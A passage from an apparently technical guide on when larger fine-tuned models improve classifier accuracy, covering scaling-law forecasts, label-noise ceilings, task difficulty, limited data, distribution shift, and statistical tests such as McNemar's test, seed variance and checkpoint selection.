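The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The second falls as the data grows, and the third falls as the model grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to networks with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data. The formula then predicted the error of the larger runs with an average relative error under 5%. For a classifier with a 25% error rate, the prediction would be off by at most about 1.3 points on average. Language-model researchers later used the same form to predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

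A team normally fine-tunes every size on the same labelled examples, so n is fixed and the middle term, j n^−q, is a constant. The floor in a fitted size curve is therefore c∞ + j n^−q, and you can't tell from the curve alone how much of it comes from each part. A floor of 6.5% could mean that nobody could get 6.5% of the cases right, or that the team has too few labelled examples. In the second case, labelling more data would lower the floor, but using a larger model would not.

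The other part, c∞, comes largely from the test labels. If 3% of them are wrong, a classifier that always gave the right answer would score 97%. *TamilEOT* (2026) estimates this limit for a classifier that decides whether a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking. The researchers checked a sample of 197 clips by ear. They found the labels 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of the test set where two recorded sources of evidence agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the rest, which gives a weighted average of 97.1%. Their best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below that limit.

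That estimate is uncertain because it relies on one listener hearing each clip once, and the researchers later corrected three of the 197 judgements. A model can also exceed such a ceiling by learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, but those extra points don't help a user who wants right answers.

On many tasks, disagreement between people is a bigger problem than wrong labels. In MNLI, for example, whether one passage follows from another is often a matter of judgement. ChaosNLI collected 100 new annotations for each of more than 1,500 MNLI examples. When *Lost in Inference* (2024) replaced the original labels with the majority label from those annotations, 32% of the labels changed. For SNLI, a similar dataset, 25% changed.

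*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) points out that ChaosNLI covers a selected subset of MNLI examples, so its 32% rate is not an estimate of the label error rate for the whole dataset. The Ettin scores also suggest that the overall rate is lower. If a third of all MNLI labels went against majority opinion, a 1B encoder could hardly reach 91.8% without reproducing many of those labels. The rate of disputable labels on the full test set is unknown, so the fitted floor of 5.5% to 6.5% may or may not be the limit set by ambiguity.

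A team can measure its own accuracy ceiling fairly cheaply by having two or three careful people relabel a few hundred test items without seeing the existing labels, then settle their disagreements. If the existing labels are 97% accurate and the current model scores 96%, a larger model has little left to gain, whatever the curve predicts. A model that scores 86% on the same test is not being held back by label noise.

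### How well larger studies predict scores

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a formula of this kind on a much larger scale, with models that had no fine-tuning. They ran 130 pretraining experiments with generative models of up to 17B parameters and up to 350B tokens of text, and scored the models on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For the main fits they used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text.

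They could not use an ordinary power law for accuracy, because on some benchmarks the scores rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a power law cannot produce the first bend. They applied it to the logarithm of accuracy instead:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, and C is the amount of training computation. The curve is S-shaped, rising from near 0 toward 1. When accuracy is high, −ln Q is almost the same as the error rate (0.051 versus 0.05 at 95% accuracy), so for a good classifier the formula is nearly the plain power law in error.

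The formula starts from zero, but a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test does not score zero. Krajewski and colleagues therefore rescaled those scores:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a score of 75% on a two-choice test, where guessing earns 50%, becomes 0.5. They found the guessing level for several benchmarks by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores, because a model with no skill at the task may still score slightly above one divided by the number of choices. The same correction makes sense for a classifier with few classes, especially if its smallest sizes score close to chance.

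The researchers fitted the formula to runs that used less computation and predicted the accuracy of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by about 2 points on average, with errors from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a second comparison in the same study, the average error was 1.5 points. Two-stage methods, which first predict the model's loss and then convert it into accuracy, were off by more than 4 points on average because the errors of the two stages compounded.

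An average error of 2 points would be small for a laboratory planning a large training run, but it is large for someone choosing between neighbouring sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so 6.7 times the computation means only about 2.6 times the parameters, or 1.4 doublings. In the families from the previous section, the last doubling added between 0.1 and 1.5 points. A typical forecast error of 2 points is too large to distinguish those gains from zero.

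Krajewski and colleagues also tried adding a constant E to the right-hand side, which gives accuracy a ceiling of e^(−E). On seven of the twelve benchmarks, the fitted ceiling stayed at 100%. On three others it was 90.3%, 91.2% and 94.7%, and the forecasts improved. The average forecast error on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. On the last two benchmarks, the fitted ceilings were 77.6% and 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct. The models used for those two fits were still far from a perfect score, so the data gave little information about where accuracy would level off. The Ettin fit has a milder version of the same weakness. A fitted limit deserves some trust only if the largest measured models are already close to it.

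Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more sceptical about such forecasts. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from pretraining loss, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret. They also found that three of the ten tasks they compared across two separate studies behaved differently in each. CommonsenseQA scores, for example, followed a clean curve in one study and went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

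The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve well-known benchmarks, while the other paper's 46 tasks included more unusual ones. When fitting their law, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, and they acknowledge that scores on tests with a pass threshold can still jump. Some of the irregularity also came from testing too narrow a range of models. On the question-answering task BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in quality, but the other covered a wider range and found one.

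Neither study fine-tuned its models for the tasks, so neither tests the forecast a team choosing a classifier has to make. Fine-tuning probably removes some of the irregular cases, because the sudden jumps tend to happen when a small model cannot do the task at all, and a model that has seen thousands of labelled examples usually scores far above chance. None of the seven families in the previous section got worse with size, but Qwen's gain per doubling grew, which none of the three formulas can produce. A team should therefore look at its own scores before fitting a curve to them.

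### A procedure for forecasting the next size

A team can make a rough forecast by fine-tuning the three smallest sizes in a family, which are the cheapest to train, then fitting two formulas and using their predictions as the ends of a range. The logarithmic law and the plain power law suit this best because each has two constants, one fewer than the number of points. The formula with a ceiling has three constants, so it would normally pass through all three points exactly, and its estimated ceiling would mostly reflect noise.

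The small models need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained text models from 4M to 268M parameters with many different training settings. With 4 settings per size, the scores showed no clear scaling law, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit. A law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Small models were harder to tune because fewer settings worked well. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134M. The study covered pretraining, and fine-tuning may be less sensitive to these settings. If the same pattern holds, a short search will leave the smallest models further below their best than the larger ones, so the fitted curve will be too steep and the predicted gain from the next size too large.

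One test of the procedure is to fit the curve to the Ettin scores for the 17M, 32M and 68M encoders and predict the score of the 150M encoder. The table gives the forecasts, with model size measured first by all the weights and then by only those outside the lookup table.

| Test | Weights counted | Power law | Logarithmic | Measured at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | All | 90.3 | 91.9 | 88.9 |
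| GLUE average | Outside the table | 89.4 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | All | 90.0 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| MNLI | Outside the table | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.2 |

The measured score falls inside the predicted range in one case out of four and 0.5 to 1.4 points below it in the other three. Both formulas assume that the error can fall to zero, so both tend to predict too high a score, and the spread between them does not cover this shared bias. Counting only the weights outside the table improves the predictions by about a point, because the first step in size is larger when counted that way. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the counting method made little difference to their pretraining curves, but it matters when fitting three points at the small end of a family.

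The range of predictions widens quickly when the forecast is two steps ahead. For the 400M encoder on MNLI, the weights outside the table predict 91.2% to 93.6%, and the measured score was 91.3%. On GLUE the predicted range is 91.6 to 94.3, and the measured score of 90.8 fell below it.

The upper end of the range is therefore the most useful number. If even the logarithmic forecast shows too small a gain to justify the extra running cost, the team can stop, because the real gain will probably be smaller still. If the gain in the lower, power-law forecast still looks worthwhile after subtracting a point or so, the team should train the next size, add its score to the other three and fit the curves again, rather than skip to the largest model based on three small ones.

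## When a larger model helps a lot, a little or not at all

Within the same family of models, a larger model can be much more accurate on one task and barely more accurate on another. Before training a large model, a team can find part of the reason by checking how many mistakes the smallest model makes, how many labelled examples the team has, whether pretraining covered similar data, and how much future inputs will differ from those examples.

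### Difficulty of the task

In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with LoRA on five multiple-choice tests. Their classification head scores one candidate answer per pass through the model, so a question with four options takes four passes, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. ARC-Challenge and SciQ consist of science questions. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two names fits a blank, for example whether the better or the worse surgeon got the easier cases. In PIQA, it chooses the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday job, and in HellaSwag, the most likely continuation of a scene.

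| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Gain per doubling, 0.6B to 1.7B | 1.7B to 4B | 4B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 63.6% | 79.6% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 10.6 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| WinoGrande | 70.8% | 78.2% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 4.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| PIQA | 77.8% | 85.0% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.0% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 6.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| SciQ | 90.7% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

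On WinoGrande, accuracy rises by 4.9 points per doubling of model size from 0.6B to 1.7B and by 5.1 points per doubling from 1.7B to 8B. On SciQ, the gain per doubling falls from 2.3 to 0.8 points over the same two steps. The 4B results show that WinoGrande's gains eventually shrink too. Most of the gain between 1.7B and 8B comes before 4B, and the doubling from 4B to 8B adds only 2.3 points. That is still more than twice what SciQ gains from the same doubling.

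Much of the difference in accuracy gains between tests comes from how many mistakes the smallest model makes. The 0.6B model gets 29% of WinoGrande questions wrong but only 9.3% of SciQ questions, so no larger model could gain more than 9.3 points on SciQ. Going from 0.6B to 8B removes 64% of the mistakes on WinoGrande and 57% on SciQ. Across all five tests, each doubling of model size removes between a fifth and a third of the mistakes on average, while the gains in points vary much more.

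Within one family, the smallest model's score is a fair guide to how much accuracy a larger model will add. The tests in the table are ordered from the lowest 0.6B score to the highest, and the total gain from 0.6B to 8B shrinks in nearly the same order, from 27 points on ARC-Challenge to 5 on SciQ. The smallest model's score was a poor guide when comparing Ettin with Gemma, but those families differed in design, pretraining and test.

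The accuracy gained from a larger model also depends on the training method. Sood and Savelka trained the same models to write the letter of the right answer instead of using a head. At 0.6B the head was better by 2.2 to 3.1 points on every test except ARC-Challenge, where the two methods were level. At 4B and 8B neither method had a clear advantage. They think small models struggle to connect an option's text with its letter, and that larger ones have learned to do so. Going from 0.6B to 8B adds 5.3 points on SciQ with the head and 8.4 with written letters. A team that trains small models to write their labels may therefore pay for a larger model when a head would have fixed the problem.

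### A yes-or-no question and hundreds of codes

German hospitals have to record every tumour with a code from ICD-10, an international catalogue of diseases that has several hundred codes for tumours alone. Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, fine-tuned eight models on about 518,000 question-answer pairs that they built from public catalogues, then tested them on 2,024 short diagnoses from a hospital in Mainz. They asked each model questions of different difficulty about the same texts, including whether the text described a tumour at all and what the exact code was. They also counted how often the first three characters of the code, which give the broad category, were right.

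| Model | Parameters | Tumour or not | First three characters | Exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6B | 98.6% | 73.4% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0B | 98.8% | 77.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8.2B | 98.7% | 77.3% | 42.5% |
| Mistral NeMo | 12.2B | 99.3% | 78.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 | 14.8B | 98.7% | 80.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 | 32.8B | 98.8% | 79.6% | 42.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7B | 98.6% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
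| Llama 3.3 | 70.6B | 99.3% | 83.3% | 57.5% |

Between the two Llama models, each doubling in size adds 0.2 points on the yes-or-no question, 1.9 on the broad category and 4.0 on the exact code. A hospital that only needs to pick out tumour diagnoses gets no noticeable benefit from using 70B instead of 8B. One that needs exact codes gains 12 points, although even the largest model is wrong four times in ten. Some of those errors are due to missing information, since reviewers who checked 100 of the diagnoses could work out the full code from the text in only 70.

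The table as a whole is a poor guide to how accuracy changes with model size. It mixes three companies' models, and Mixtral uses only part of its weights for any one input. Lenz and colleagues gave every model the same LoRA settings, so the larger ones had more trainable weights. They also stored the larger models at reduced precision and reported each model's results from the training epoch that scored best on the test diagnoses. Qwen3 32B scored below the 14B version after its training became unstable and the researchers lowered its learning rate. They suspect that the settings did not suit it. But the 32B model also scored lower on exact codes before any fine-tuning, at 12.6% against 16.8% for the 14B, so the unstable training may not be the whole explanation.

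The number of classes alone doesn't determine difficulty. A second catalogue, which records where in the body a tumour is, has about half as many codes in the training data, yet every model did worse on it. The 70B Llama had the best exact score, 39.6%. Lenz and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to weaker coverage in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their training set had 163,200 questions about ICD-10 tumour codes and only 13,380 about locations, with fewer alternative wordings for each one.

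### Few labelled examples

A large model has more weights to fit than a small one, so with few examples it can more easily learn chance patterns in the training set that don't hold elsewhere. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) looked for this effect in models that find solar panels on rooftops in Madagascar. The task is object detection, drawing a box around each panel, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. They scored the models by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

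One study compared five sizes of the YOLO11 detector, from 2.6M to 57M weights, using four amounts of data from a set of 8,977 drone photographs and three image resolutions. Each combination was run three times, for 180 runs in total. The 9.5M model had the best score, 0.464. The 2.6M model reached 0.459, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and all three larger models scored lower.

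Resolution mattered more. With all the training data, the smallest model scored 0.422 on images 416 pixels wide and 0.459 at 1,280 pixels. The typical panel fills less than 1% of the photograph, so its texture disappears at low resolution, and a larger model cannot recover it. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi report that small models at 1,280 pixels were the best choice for both accuracy and speed. The speed result is surprising because those images have over nine times as many pixels as the 416-pixel ones, so a team should time its own models before relying on it.

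The larger detectors were still improving as training images were added. Going from half the images to all of them raised the 25M model's score by 0.025 and the smallest model's by 0.007, so more images might have reversed the ranking. All sizes trained for 50 passes with the same settings, which may have suited some better than others.

Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi attribute the result to the number of weights per training image and to pretraining that did not carry over. Their evidence for the second is that the pretrained models scored almost zero on solar panels before fine-tuning. But COCO, the pretraining dataset, has no solar-panel class, so the models would probably have scored near zero even if the features they had learned were useful. A comparison with detectors trained from random weights would have shown whether pretraining helped.

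The ARC-Challenge results are a strong counterexample to any simple rule about weights per example. Sood and Savelka had only 1,119 training questions for it, by far the fewest of their five tests, yet it was the test where larger models helped most. At 8B that is about seven million weights per question, although LoRA trains only a small fraction of them. The larger models had already learned the science in pretraining. With prompting alone, the 0.6B model scored 27.6%, close to guessing, while the 1.7B model scored 73.1% and the 8B model 90.0%. Fine-tuning then added only one point at 8B.

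A team with few labels can run the same check in an afternoon by prompting two or three model sizes before training any of them. If the larger model does well when prompted, the extra size is likely to help. A poor result is harder to interpret. The prompted 8B model scored only 61% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, but fine-tuning it still helped.

A larger model can also bring no gain when labels are plentiful. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, Weytjens and Weber (2026) predicted the next step in business processes, such as a request to reimburse travel costs, from the steps so far. They used seven event logs, the largest with 1.1 million examples. They fine-tuned language models with 39M to 4B weights, replacing the input and output layers so that each step became a single token. They also trained much smaller networks from scratch. Within each family of models,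 larger versions were not consistently better, and pretrained models did not consistently outperform the same designs trained from scratch.

Their simplest baseline, which takes a second or two to build, predicts whichever step most often followed the current one in the training data. The fine-tuned language models clearly beat it on two of the seven logs. In one of the other five, the ten most common sequences of steps made up 78% of all examples, which left little for a more complex model to learn. In another, with 324 possible steps and few repeated sequences, every model did badly. Weytjens and Weber suggest that what a model learns from ordinary language helps little with strings of process codes.

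The experiments included no model above 4B and covered only some training settings, so the result does not rule out a gain from better tuning. The counting baseline is still worth copying. If a method that simple comes close to a fine-tuned small model, a larger model can extract little more from the same inputs, and the team would probably gain more by recording additional information about each case.

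### Inputs unlike the training examples

A test set drawn at random from the labelled data measures how well a model handles data like its training data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured the effect of size on familiar and unfamiliar material separately. They fine-tuned fourteen generative models, with 135M to 14B weights, to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments. The training data held 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. One test used new participants in those same experiments, and the other used eighteen experiments absent from the training data.

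The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A drop of 0.1 nats means the model gave the person's choice about 10% more probability on average. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size lowers the score across the eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that Oh and Gobet considered comparable.

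| Family | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of size on familiar experiments but preserved most of it on new ones. After fine-tuning, the eight models' scores differed by at most 0.028 nats on the familiar experiments and 0.244 on the new ones. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14B Qwen3 that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did on the new ones.

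On familiar experiments, raising the LoRA rank or adding data was a cheaper way to improve than using a larger model. LoRA's rank controls the size of the matrices it adds. The 0.6B Qwen3 at rank 64 scored 0.513, about the same as the 14B model's 0.516 at rank 4. Each doubling of the data helped the 14B model less, lowering its score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats. Even the last gain was about twice what doubling model size brought the Qwen3 family. Oh and Gobet varied rank and data only on familiar experiments, so neither is a proven substitute for size on new ones.

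People's choices are partly random, and the scores on familiar experiments may be close to the best any model could reach. An ordinary classifier whose task has clear right answers might keep more of its gain from size. The score also depends on how confident a model is, so some of the advantage on new experiments could come from larger models being less sure of wrong answers, which would not make them right more often. The DINOv3 image models give some support, though, since their accuracy also rose far more with size on drawings and sculptures than on ordinary photographs.

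A team can tell which case applies by keeping a second test set that resembles its future inputs, such as the most recent months of data or all the examples from one customer. If two sizes score alike on the random test set but the larger one is well ahead on the second, the random test set understates the larger model's benefit. If they score alike on both, the smaller model is probably enough until the inputs change in a way the team did not anticipate.

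### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

Many papers report that a small fine-tuned model beats a much larger one that was only prompted. This result is useful to a team choosing between the two approaches, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant, because fine-tuning can improve the larger model too. In Sood and Savelka's results on HellaSwag, a fine-tuned 1.7B model scored 90.8% and a prompted 8B model scored 80.1%. Once fine-tuned, the 8B model scored 95.6%, making about half as many mistakes as the fine-tuned 1.7B model. On ARC-Challenge, the prompted 8B model beat the fine-tuned 1.7B model, 90.0% to 79.6%.

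Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared nine models at sorting descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. ConfliBERT, a 110M encoder pretrained on texts about armed conflict, scored 79.7% on a sample of 2,000 incidents. A fine-tuned general-purpose encoder of similar size scored 75.8%, and a fine-tuned 8B Llama scored 72.9%. The six prompted models scored from 31.1% (the 9B Gemma 2) to 65.9% (Gemini 3 Flash). A prompted 8B Llama scored 31.3%, so fine-tuning accounts for a difference of about 40 points between two models of the same size. Meher gave the prompted models one plain instruction with no examples, and a better prompt would probably have narrowed the gap.

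Comparing the three fine-tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because they also differ in design and pretraining. Meher attributes ConfliBERT's lead over the other encoder to rare attack types. ConfliBERT's F1 on hijackings was 0.70, against 0.37 for the other encoder, while their scores on bombings were almost the same. But the largest difference in the number of incidents found was in assassinations, which are not especially rare. On the full test set, ConfliBERT found 483 more assassinations than the other encoder, compared with 191 more incidents across the three rarest types.

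Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, compared Llama models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B on recognising which kind of harm a mental-health text described. With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on the three best-covered kinds of harm rose with size, from 33% at 1B to 65% at 3B, 76% at 8B and 84% at 70B. The 1B model got its 33% by labelling every text as suicide or self-harm, but it reached 86% after fine-tuning.

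Pinzuti and colleagues conclude that targeted training can recover much of the performance usually attributed to scale. Their data support this in comparisons with prompted models. DistilBERT, an encoder far smaller than any of the Llamas, also reached about 84% after fine-tuning. The texts may have been unusually easy to learn from, because GPT-3.5 wrote the unsafe ones and chose their categories, and a trained model can learn patterns in its phrasing. The researchers fine-tuned only the smallest Llama. Without a fine-tuned 3B, 8B or 70B model on the same texts, it is unclear whether 86% is near the limit of the task or whether a larger model would have halved the remaining errors.

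## Checking that a small gain is real and which errors it removes

In the families compared earlier, the last doubling of size added between 0.1 and 1.5 points. A difference that small can arise by chance if the test set happens to suit the larger model or if one training run goes unusually well. A team should rule out both before it pays for the larger model. It should also check which mistakes the larger model avoids, since a missed fraud and a false alarm rarely cost the same.

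### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the inputs a classifier will meet, so accuracy on it differs a little from accuracy on all future inputs. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. With accuracy p written as a fraction and n test items, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 95% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.22 points. About 95 test sets in 100 give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a measured 95.0% is consistent with a true accuracy between 94.6% and 95.4%. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.69 points.

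Suppose a smaller model scores 95% and a larger one scores 95.5%. If the team tested them on separate sets of 10,000 items, both scores would contribute sampling error, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.30 points. Two equally good models would then show a gap of half a point or more about one time in ten.

Testing both models on the same items removes much of this noise, because a batch of unusually hard items lowers both scores and the effect largely cancels in the difference.

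### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Here is one way the scores of 95.0% and 95.5% could arise on the same 10,000 items:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 9,380 | 120 |
| Smaller model wrong | 170 | 330 |

The models share 9,380 right answers and 330 wrong ones, and these items contain no information about which model is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 290 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 290 tosses of a coin. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

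(b − c)² / (b + c) = (170 − 120)² / (170 + 120) = 8.6

The p-value is about 0.003, so equally accurate models would produce a split this uneven about three times in a thousand. From the same counts, the standard error of the gain is √290 / 10,000, or 0.17 points, so the true gain probably lies between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The larger model is very likely better, but its true gain could be less than half the measured one.

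On 1,000 items, the same half-point gain might come from disagreements that split 17 to 12. The statistic falls to 0.86 and the p-value rises to about 0.35. With so few disagreements, computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better, and it gives a p-value of 0.46. This test set is too small to separate the models, so the result does not show that they are equally good.

### How large the test set has to be

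The test size depends on the gain g and on d, the share of items that exactly one model gets right. With both written as fractions, the rough formula is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. In the worked example d is 2.9%, but it can be higher when accuracy is lower. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared two versions of a 395M encoder that both scored about 87%, one of them trained with a tenth of its labels deliberately wrong. On 7.2% of the items, exactly one of the two was right.

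| Gain to detect | d = 1% | d = 2.9% | d = 7.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3,100 items | 9,100 items | 22,600 items |
| 0.1 points | 78,500 items | 228,000 items | 565,000 items |

With 1,000 items and d at 2.9%, the smallest gain a team can reliably detect is about 1.5 points.

Few teams can label 228,000 items, but McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. So a team can run both models on an unlabelled pool of that size and label only the items where their answers differ. At d = 2.9% that is about 6,600 labels, plus a few more if there are more than two classes, because the models can then give different answers that are both wrong.

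The formula assumes that the test items are independent. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Its 6,975 test items came from only 50 patients, and one difficult patient can affect a hundred items. Treating the items as independent would give a margin of about 0.9 points either side of an 81% score. The researchers instead drew 50 patients at random with replacement, recomputed the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. This gave a margin of about 3 points, the same as about 650 independent items would give.

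The same method, applied to the difference between two models, gave a gain of 2.70 points from 9B to 27B (range 1.26 to 4.25). Two 27B models from different releases differed by 0.86 points (range 0.05 to 1.61). That range just excludes zero, but the two models' order reversed on the 15 patients set aside for development, so Ibrahim and colleagues treat the difference as small at most.

### Variation between training runs

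McNemar's test compares two particular trained models. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) distinguishes this from comparing two training procedures, whose results vary from run to run. A team that will train once and deploy that model needs to compare the trained models, while one that will retrain every few months needs to compare the procedures to learn whether the larger size will usually do better.

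The variation comes from the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, it determines the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples, among other things. Khan and Misri fine-tuned their encoder with four seeds on 2,818 examples, and all four models scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. With 564 examples, two seeds gave 78.7% and 80.9%.

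The close agreement among the first four is probably partly luck. On average, two of them gave different answers on 9.5% of the test items. Their scores on the seven tasks in the test had standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.3 points. If the scores had varied independently across tasks, the overall scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points instead of 0.1.

Other tasks are much less stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and 2.8 points for deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. On two other tasks it was 12.8 and 18.2 points. Both tasks have only two possible answers, and their average scores were 73% and 70%, so some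 runs probably learned almost nothing. Tasks with more training examples tended to vary less, but the link was weak.

A single training run can make a model's score look more precise than it is. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) measured one BERT model on financial news, and it scored 96% with a standard error of half a point. When they trained the same model with 100 seeds, the average score was 88% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. They did not tune the models, so a team that does should see less variation.

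Training each size with several seeds and comparing the average accuracies reduces the noise from random seeds. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each size has k runs, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2/k). Ibrahim and colleagues' 9B model had a standard deviation of 0.55 points over three seeds. At s = 0.5, three runs per size give a standard error of 0.41 points, which is too large to confirm a half-point gain, and eight runs reduce it to 0.25. At s = 0.2, three runs are enough to confirm a gain of that size. More seeds don't enlarge the test set, so the gain still has to pass the paired test.

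A team with few labelled examples can also randomly split them into training and test items again for every run. In experiments by Eve and colleagues, using 20 splits reduced the noise as much as using a single test set up to about 11 times larger. This requires 20 training runs for each classifier size.

### Unequal tuning and chosen checkpoints

Comparing a larger model with a poorly set up small one exaggerates the gain from size. Ibrahim and colleagues' 0.8B model averaged 54.3% when they trained it with a new scoring head, which is worse than always answering "eligible" (56.5%). The same size averaged 70.7% when they started from weights already adapted to clinical notes, and 74.1% when they trained it to write its verdict as a word. The 9B model scored 78.3% with a new head, which puts it 24, 8 or 4 points ahead, depending on the small model's setup.

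Every size should therefore get the same number of tuning trials, and the search should cover the learning rates that suit each one. If the best learning rate for a size is the highest or lowest the team tried, the search was too narrow. The pretraining experiments in the section on curve fitting suggest that small models may need more trials than large ones.

Training also saves a series of versions, called checkpoints, and the team has to choose one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reports a median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints, across 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. Teams may be tempted to score every checkpoint on the test set and report the highest score, as in the Mastercard study.

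Choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflates the result, as reporting the best of many tuning runs does. If twelve checkpoints were equally good and their sampling errors independent, the best score would be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average. At 95% accuracy, that is about 1.1 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 items and 0.4 on 10,000. Real checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared choosing on the test set with choosing on separate validation data, for one classifier on six tasks. The checkpoint chosen on the test set scored 0 to 0.8 F1 points higher on five tasks and 1.9 points higher on the sixth. These differences are similar in size to the gain from a larger model.

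Choosing checkpoints by test score inflates the reported scores, and this inflation cancels between sizes only if they have equally many checkpoints and equally noisy scores. The rule for choosing checkpoints can change a comparison even when it doesn't use the test set. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compared two designs for detecting computer intrusions. One had a large lead with checkpoints chosen by validation loss, but a much smaller one with the final checkpoints of the same runs.

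Keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default for a team with little validation data. In 60 of their runs on mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on about 300 validation examples gained 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, with a range of −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss lost 0.70 points. Their models were generative, so the result may differ for a classifier with a head.

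### Rare classes and false alarms

A gain that passes these checks can still leave the most important errors in place. Suppose 10,000 test messages include 100 frauds, of which the smaller model catches 60 and the larger one 75. If both models raise the same number of false alarms, the larger one is only 0.15 points more accurate, although it catches a quarter more fraud. Another model could gain half a point of accuracy by raising fewer false alarms, without catching more fraud.

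Recall on a rare class is measured only on that class's examples, so a recall of 60% on 100 frauds has a standard error of 4.9 points. McNemar's test also works on the frauds alone. If the larger model catches 20 frauds that the smaller one misses, and misses 5 that the smaller one catches, the exact p-value is 0.004. A team with fewer examples of the rare class should collect more before analyzing anything else.

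Recall can also vary far more than accuracy between seeds. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on one dataset had a standard deviation of 2.2 points in accuracy and 25.6 points in recall. Average accuracy was only 51%, so this is an extreme case.

Each size also needs its own decision threshold. A team can choose thresholds that give the sizes the same false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a model flags, and then compare their recall. For a rate of 1%, it can score 5,000 harmless validation items with each model and set that model's threshold so that 50 items score above it. It then freezes the thresholds and measures recall on the test set.

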